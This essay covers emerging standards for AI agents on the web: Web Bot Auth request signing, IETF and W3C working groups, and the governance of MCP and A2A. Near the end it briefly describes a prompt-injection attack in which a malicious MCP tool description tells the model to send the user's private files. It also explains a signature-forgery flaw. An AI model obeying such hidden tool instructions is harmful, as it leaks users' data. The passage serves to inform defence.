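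Network addresses are harder to fake but hard to interpret. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, so the address belongs to the cloud company, and another customer may be using it next month. An operator could instead agree a password with individual websites, but could not do so with all of them.

Web Bot Auth, the protocol in Meunier and Major's draft, uses a key pair, two linked numbers that a program generates together. The private key produces signatures, which the public key can check but not produce. Suppose the operator of the haulage firm's agent owns the domain `agent.example`.

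1. The operator generates a key pair and keeps the private key on its own servers.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
3. When the agent requests the bridge article, it signs the request and adds three headers.
4. The newspaper's server, or a network company in front of it, fetches the directory, finds the key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.

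The request might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /archive/bridge/closure.html HTTP/1.1
Host: courier.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;
    keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0Sq...:
```

`@authority` stands for the newspaper's domain, so the signature fails at any other site. The `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key. The signature also covers the `Signature-Agent` address, so nobody can relabel a signed request as their own.

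The signature in this example doesn't cover the path, so anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature to open other pages on the newspaper's site until it expires, 60 seconds after the agent created it. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare suggests roughly a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature is being reused. If the agent also signs the path, a captured signature works only for that page.

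A subtler mistake, looking up stored public keys by fingerprint alone, would let an impostor in. Suppose a scraper publishes a key on its own domain and makes one request that correctly names that domain, so the newspaper's software stores the key. The scraper then signs a second request with the same key but gives Google's address in `Signature-Agent`. The software finds the key, verifies the signature and logs a visit from Google. Google can't detect this, because nobody fetched its directory. The draft therefore requires software to store each key together with the address it came from.

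Ordinary testing would probably miss that flaw, since every honest request passes with or without it. Two companies can discover that their programs are incompatible by trying them together, but they are much less likely to discover that both accept the same forgery. This is a good reason to have experts look for ways to attack a security protocol before many sites depend on it.

A valid signature shows only that somebody holding a key published at `agent.example` signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. An operator with a bad reputation can start again by registering another domain.

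### A working group that began behind

Thibault Meunier, an engineer at Cloudflare, had a version of the draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), at the IETF by April 2025. Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July. Nottingham, who also chairs AIPREF, proposed a working group. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* describes the community as one that "appears to be converging on cryptographic identity as a solution". The IETF chartered the group on 23 October.

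The convergence was incomplete. At the group's meeting in Montreal twelve days later, several experienced participants challenged the documents and asked what problem they were meant to solve, according to IETF minutes (2025). Brian Campbell thought an existing method, in which both sides present certificates when they connect, would require fewer resources. Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can publish anyone else's public key on their own site. Kevin O'Connor expected a negative effect on the web as a whole. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations and returned to discussing the reasons for the work.

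The charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* set April 2026 as the date for sending the main specifications to the Internet Engineering Steering Group. The working group adopted its first document, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), only on 1 September, according to the document's history page. Sandor Major of Google co-wrote the document, which builds on RFC 9421, an IETF standard for signing web requests published in February 2024. The IETF had therefore formally approved the underlying cryptography before Cloudflare used it, but not the rules for bots.

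Cloudflare's early start has already created a little extra work for developers. Earlier versions put a plain address in the `Signature-Agent` header, while the current draft requires a labelled one, as in the example. Some deployed agents still send the old form. The draft lets websites accept both, so developers who want to recognise all current agents must also support a format that the working group never approved.

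The charter also limits what the newspaper can learn from signatures. It excludes any vocabulary for a bot's intentions, any system for rating bots, and any method of telling unsigned bots from people. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026), a digital identity consultant, sees little direct duplication between IETF groups because AIPREF handles preferences while Web Bot Auth handles identity. The newspaper can learn that `agent.example` sent a request, and AIPREF may eventually let it refuse training, but neither group is writing a way for the agent to declare that it is fetching a page for training. An operator may add and sign its own header to declare this, but it would have to invent the vocabulary.

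Large companies now sign some of their traffic, including requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's hosted browser for agents. In May 2026, Google published instructions for checking Google-Agent's signatures, but it calls the system experimental, signs only some requests, and tells websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing a few requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October without announcing it. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for shopping agents on the same foundation.

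### Who decides which agents are legitimate

Critics worry more about how websites will use the mathematics than about the mathematics itself. Slides shown to the working group and archived by the IETF predict that sites will block their "opponents". Walmart could shut out Amazon's price checks, and X could shut out researchers who study hate speech on it. The slides compare the result to an internet without net neutrality, where favoured clients get faster access and others pay more or receive false data. The EFF, which has criticised the IETF's work on automated access, says comparison shopping and investigations of discrimination are among the activities that depend on using software to read public pages.

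A few companies could also end up deciding for everyone else which agents count as verified. Cloudflare treats an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator registers its key directory, so a researcher who follows the draft fully may still need Cloudflare's approval.

Defenders of Web Bot Auth can reply that websites already discriminate by network address, which favours large companies more than the protocol does. Dedicated addresses are expensive, whereas a student can generate a key pair for free and publish it on a cheap domain. The protocol requires no licence or central register. Meunier and Major say it "empowers small and large agents to share their identity", and the charter requires the group to consider the effects on the web's openness and avoid bottlenecks.

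This reply is right about the protocol but doesn't address the policy built around it. A signature from an unfamiliar agent lets a website recognise that agent when it returns, but someone still has to decide whether to trust it, and most websites will leave that decision to a network company. Signatures also make it easier to refuse everyone without one. No site can sensibly do that yet, because Google and Meta leave much of their own traffic unsigned, but the option will become more attractive as large operators sign more.

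In September 2026, more than 300 media representatives lobbied the US Congress for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require anyone who uses automated tools to visit websites to identify themselves and state their purpose. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots*, accept that publishers have a legitimate complaint but think the bill would also hurt journalists. They cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that used scraping to gather more than 31,000 financial disclosures by senior government employees. A reporter who had to announce such a project could lose access to the evidence.

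Eric Rescorla, one of the objectors in Montreal, later proposed a technical alternative with Richard Barnes of Cisco. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that would let a website separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how often they visit, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would suit a newspaper that only wants to protect its server, but not one that wants to admit OpenAI and refuse Meta, or that needs to know whom to sue. The draft is still an individual proposal, but it shows an advantage of open procedures. Under Cloudflare's own programme, a critic could complain about signed identities but couldn't put a competing design before the same engineers.

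### The person behind the agent

Suppose 10,000 people use the same agent, and one of them has it post abuse under a newspaper's articles. The newspaper can identify the agent but not the person, so it must either put up with the abuse or block the agent for the other 9,999 people too. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server.

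Cloudflare's Hashed User ID lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. The ID is a scrambled code computed from the account's identity, so the site can recognise an abusive user without learning their name. Cloudflare's coalition plans to take agent identity to the IETF but has not named its members. The Web Bot Auth group can't take up the whole problem because its current charter excludes authenticating the end user.

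Sites could also use this code to track people. If a person's code were identical everywhere, the newspaper, a pharmacy and an employer could compare their logs and find that the same person had visited all three. A different code for each site would prevent that comparison and still let each site block an abuser. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agents can expose more than browsing does. Visits to airline websites show that someone may want to fly, but an agent's instructions might also reveal a medical condition, a budget, and a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about.

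Flanagan also questions whether websites need identity as often as their operators think. A ferry company needs to know that an agent is authorised to spend the haulage firm's money, and it can check this without learning which employee gave the instruction. Knowing which software sent a booking does little to help the company decide whether to accept it.

### Four ways to use a website

An agent can book the ferry by reading the company's pages and filling in the form as a person would, though it may misread the timetable or press the wrong button. Four newer projects give it other ways to book.

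With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the ferry company runs a server that offers tools, such as `find_sailings` and `book_vehicle`. The agent's software requests the list of tools and receives a plain-language description of each one and the inputs it requires. The model picks a tool, the software sends the request, and the server returns the sailings or the booking, so the agent doesn't have to open the company's web pages.

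Agent2Agent (A2A) is used when the ferry company has an agent too. That agent describes what it can do in a card published at a known address. The haulage firm's agent sends it a task, such as booking a Thursday crossing for a 16-metre lorry. The ferry agent can ask whether the lorry carries dangerous goods, work on the task for an hour, and then return a booking. Neither company has to reveal which tools its agent uses.

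NLWeb adds a question-answering service to a website. The newspaper would install it and load its articles and schema.org descriptions. People or agents could then ask whether the bridge is open to lorries. An NLWeb site also works as an MCP server. R.V. Guha, a founder of schema.org, created the project at Microsoft.

WebMCP works inside a page already open in the user's browser. The ferry company's page registers some of its own functions as tools, and an agent in the browser calls them instead of clicking through the form. The user stays logged in and can watch. WebMCP borrows the idea of tools from MCP and puts it into the browser, but it is not a version of MCP for remote servers.

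| Protocol | Author and release | Licence | Governing body | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic, November 2024 | MIT, moving to Apache 2.0 for new contributions | Agentic AI Foundation | Over 10,000 active public servers by December 2025, by Anthropic's count |
| A2A | Google, April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Linux Foundation | Over 100 companies had declared support by June 2025 |
| NLWeb | Microsoft, May 2025 | MIT | None outside the project | About a dozen launch partners, including Tripadvisor and Shopify |
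| WebMCP | Google and Microsoft engineers, August 2025 | W3C's agreement for community contributors | W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group | Chrome began testing it in early 2026 |

These adoption figures measure different things. Ten thousand servers show that developers find MCP worth offering, but as with llms.txt, a count of publishers doesn't show how many agents use what they publish. Declaring support takes a company even less effort than publishing a server. The best evidence for MCP is that Anthropic's main competitors built it into their own products, though they had no reason to do Anthropic a favour.

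All the licences let developers use the text and code for free. MCP's move from MIT to Apache 2.0 adds an explicit patent licence from each contributor.

### From one company to a foundation

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, eleven weeks after announcing it. Anthropic kept MCP for about a year, then handed it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Anthropic founded the new foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, which each contributed projects of their own. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and Bloomberg also backed it.

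A company that builds its products on a competitor's protocol risks a sudden change of terms. OpenAI, for example, would be in a weak position if Anthropic owned MCP's name and could rewrite the licence for later versions. A foundation removes much of that risk, and it can act faster than a standards body because it takes over an existing project, including its code and maintainers.

Member companies pay fees to the Agentic AI Foundation. Its governing board controls the budget, recruits members and admits new projects, but doesn't design the protocols. MCP kept its existing maintainers when it moved to the foundation, and they take part as individuals. Anyone may propose a change to the protocol, but a maintainer has to sponsor the proposal, a core group decides on it, and the lead maintainers can veto the result.

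This arrangement is more open than schema.org's, where Google runs the project and owns the web address. It is less open than the IETF's, because existing maintainers choose who makes decisions, and an outsider whose objection goes unanswered has no appeals process like the IETF's. The ferry company can read and comment on every proposal, but the haulage firm's customers, whose personal details the protocol may carry, have no obvious representative.

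This probably matters less for MCP than for AIPREF's vocabulary. A ferry company that dislikes MCP can decline to run a server, and agents will use its ordinary pages. Both sides of an MCP connection want it to work, as the publishers and search engines did with event markup. The exception is what agents may do with a person's logins and money, because a choice that is convenient for developers can put users at risk.

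### The IETF looks for something to standardise

*Agentic AI communications*, a post by an IETF participant that the IETF published in January 2026, considers which parts of agent traffic need standards. It concentrates on agents that communicate with other organisations' agents and tools, and sets aside conversations between people and their own agents, which differ from product to product. In its example, a person asks a chatbot for restaurants in Shenzhen, then wants it to book a table through another company's agent. The booking raises questions about how the first agent finds the second, which credentials it hands over, and when it must stop and ask the person.

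The post claims that work done in a standards organisation usually reaches further than work by a single vendor. MCP doesn't fit that claim well, since it had spread through the industry before the IETF had a group to discuss it. An Internet-Draft in the IETF's archive argues more carefully that MCP and A2A already build on IETF standards for web requests, encryption and permissions. It says they still lack some things that agents need to work across many organisations, including a common way to find other agents and a verifiable record of who delegated a task to whom.

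The IETF usually tests interest in new work with a birds-of-a-feather session (BoF), an open meeting held before a working group exists. A BoF in March 2026 tried to coordinate the many agent-to-agent efforts inside and outside the IETF, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026). Rescorla complained that the sponsors of a July session in Vienna on how agents find each other would solve the easy part and "have no plan to solve anything difficult" (IETF, 2026). Forkast reports that the IETF deferred that work.

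A larger session in Vienna considered a group called agentproto. Its sponsors, from companies including Huawei, Nokia, China Mobile, Cisco and Alibaba, proposed a shared layer for managing long exchanges between agents. For example, a traveller whose agent is booking a flight and a hotel through two other agents might decide to cancel only the hotel. The cancellation has to reach the hotel agent and stop that booking without affecting the flight, even if one connection has dropped.

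The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a show of hands on whether to proceed.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
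| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

IETF participants wanted a group, but not the one proposed. More than three times as many people volunteered to write or review documents as to implement them, which is a poor sign for an organisation whose motto endorses "running code". *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the IETF had chartered the group, but the minutes record only a non-binding poll, and the charter still had to be revised.

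Santosh Pallagatti asked why MCP and A2A would rebuild themselves on a new IETF layer when they already handle these exchanges at scale. The chairs' slides in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) concede that the IETF can coordinate with both projects but "cannot direct" them. A participant from MCP had proposed a change to the draft charter, which was a sign of some cooperation. Stephen Farrell suggested letting others build a working example first and then filling the gaps. Hardie suggested a narrower protocol for passing context between parties, which MCP and A2A developers might see as an addition rather than a replacement.

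Some researchers also doubt that agents need much new technology. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025) argues that "careful extensions of the web as we know it" would be enough for agents to exchange messages, keep track of a task and find one another.

By the November meeting in San Francisco, much of the attention had moved to identity and responsibility. Two working groups that deal with permissions and the identity of software met jointly. Flanagan reports a discussion of whether an identifier should stand for a program or for one running copy of it, which matters when an agent creates a second agent for part of a job. A separate BoF, called AUDIT, considered how to trace what agents do. If the haulage firm's agent books the wrong ferry, a reliable record could show whether the firm gave a bad instruction, its agent misread the instruction, or the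 ferry company's agent changed the booking. The IETF's agenda barred presentations of solutions, so this work is at an early stage.

### W3C's lighter groups

W3C has more influence over WebMCP than the IETF has over MCP, because WebMCP adds a feature to browsers and browser makers are used to working through W3C. Google and Microsoft engineers brought WebMCP to a W3C Community Group soon after publishing it, so outsiders could comment before most websites had written any code for it. WebMCP would have to move to a Working Group before it could become a W3C Recommendation.

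A separate AI Agent Protocol Community Group has been writing its own specification. Chang (2025) reports that its members discussed how two agents should prove their identities to each other, and left one proposed change open into January for further review. In April 2026 somebody proposed another group, for a registry of agent identities. Such a group starts once five people support it (W3C, *Proposed Group*, 2026). An announcement that "W3C is working on agent identity" may therefore refer to a few volunteers, with no commitment from any browser maker or AI company.

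### The robots.txt order at a faster pace

The dates show how far each format has come.

| Format | First published | Early use | Move to a shared body | Formal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | February 1994 | Most robots by mid-1994 | None before the IETF | 2022 |
| MCP | November 2024 | OpenAI from March 2025 | Foundation, December 2025 | None |
| A2A | April 2025 | Company endorsements in 2025 | Foundation, June 2025 | None |
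| NLWeb | May 2025 | Launch partners | None | None |
| WebMCP | August 2025 | Browser tests in 2026 | W3C Community Group, 2025 | None |
| Web Bot Auth | April 2025 | Cloudflare from July 2025 | IETF working group, October 2025 | None, adopted draft in September 2026 |

MCP began much as robots.txt did. Most robot authors agreed to Koster's proposal within four months, and OpenAI adopted MCP four months after Anthropic published it. But robots.txt then had no formal maintainer for most of 25 years, whereas MCP was on its fourth version after a year and then moved to an organisation that could maintain it.

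MCP may therefore stay with the foundation rather than move to the IETF. Google took robots.txt to the IETF because nobody else could settle its ambiguities. MCP's maintainers can already settle ambiguities in their protocol, so they would gain less from an RFC and would give up control to get one. Cloudflare, by contrast, is deploying Web Bot Auth while a working group revises it. That group at least includes engineers from both companies that send requests and companies that receive them.

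Early release has led to security problems. The first version of MCP had no agreed way for a remote server to check who was calling it. A revision in March 2025 added one based on OAuth, the IETF's framework for letting one program act for a user at another service. Under that revision, each MCP server was supposed to issue access permissions as well as accept them. Aaron Parecki, an editor of the next version of OAuth, objected that companies already keep those jobs separate, and the June revision separated them. Expert review before release would very likely have caught this problem. It was still caught within weeks, without a formal process, because the text was public and a specialist happened to read it.

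A standards body would not have prevented some other weaknesses. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that the author of a malicious MCP server could hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user often doesn't see. The description of a tool for listing ferry sailings could include an instruction to send the tool the user's private files. The message would still follow the protocol, because the flaw lies in how models respond to text. NLWeb's weakness was a programming error, which can also occur in software built to an approved standard. Soon after NLWeb's release, two researchers found that a specially written web address could make a server return files containing secret keys. Microsoft fixed the bug in July 2025.

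Changes to MCP have also broken compatibility. The March 2025 revision replaced the way agents connect to remote servers and let them bundle several requests, but the June revision removed the bundling. At the agentproto session in July 2026, Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next version would drop MCP's own sessions, which let a server remember an exchange from one request to the next. Every such change gives the ferry company's developers another version to support.

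But Gerber's point also counts against standardising too soon. The agentproto sponsors were asking for a session layer just as MCP, the most widely used protocol, was removing its own. One of MCP's critics took that as evidence that sessions are hard and need a better design, but it could equally mean that most tools don't need them. An IETF standard written in 2025 might have locked in a feature that developers were about to discard, and an RFC is harder to withdraw than a version of MCP.

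The need for exact messages is therefore only a modest reason to prefer a standards body. MCP developers mostly get compatibility from shared code libraries and frequent testing, which a foundation can maintain. The case is stronger for Web Bot Auth, because ordinary testing won't expose a forgery and a bad design would also hurt researchers and archivists, whom no foundation member has to consult. The format is also easier to fix now, while few requests carry a signature and the working group can change it without cutting off many agents.
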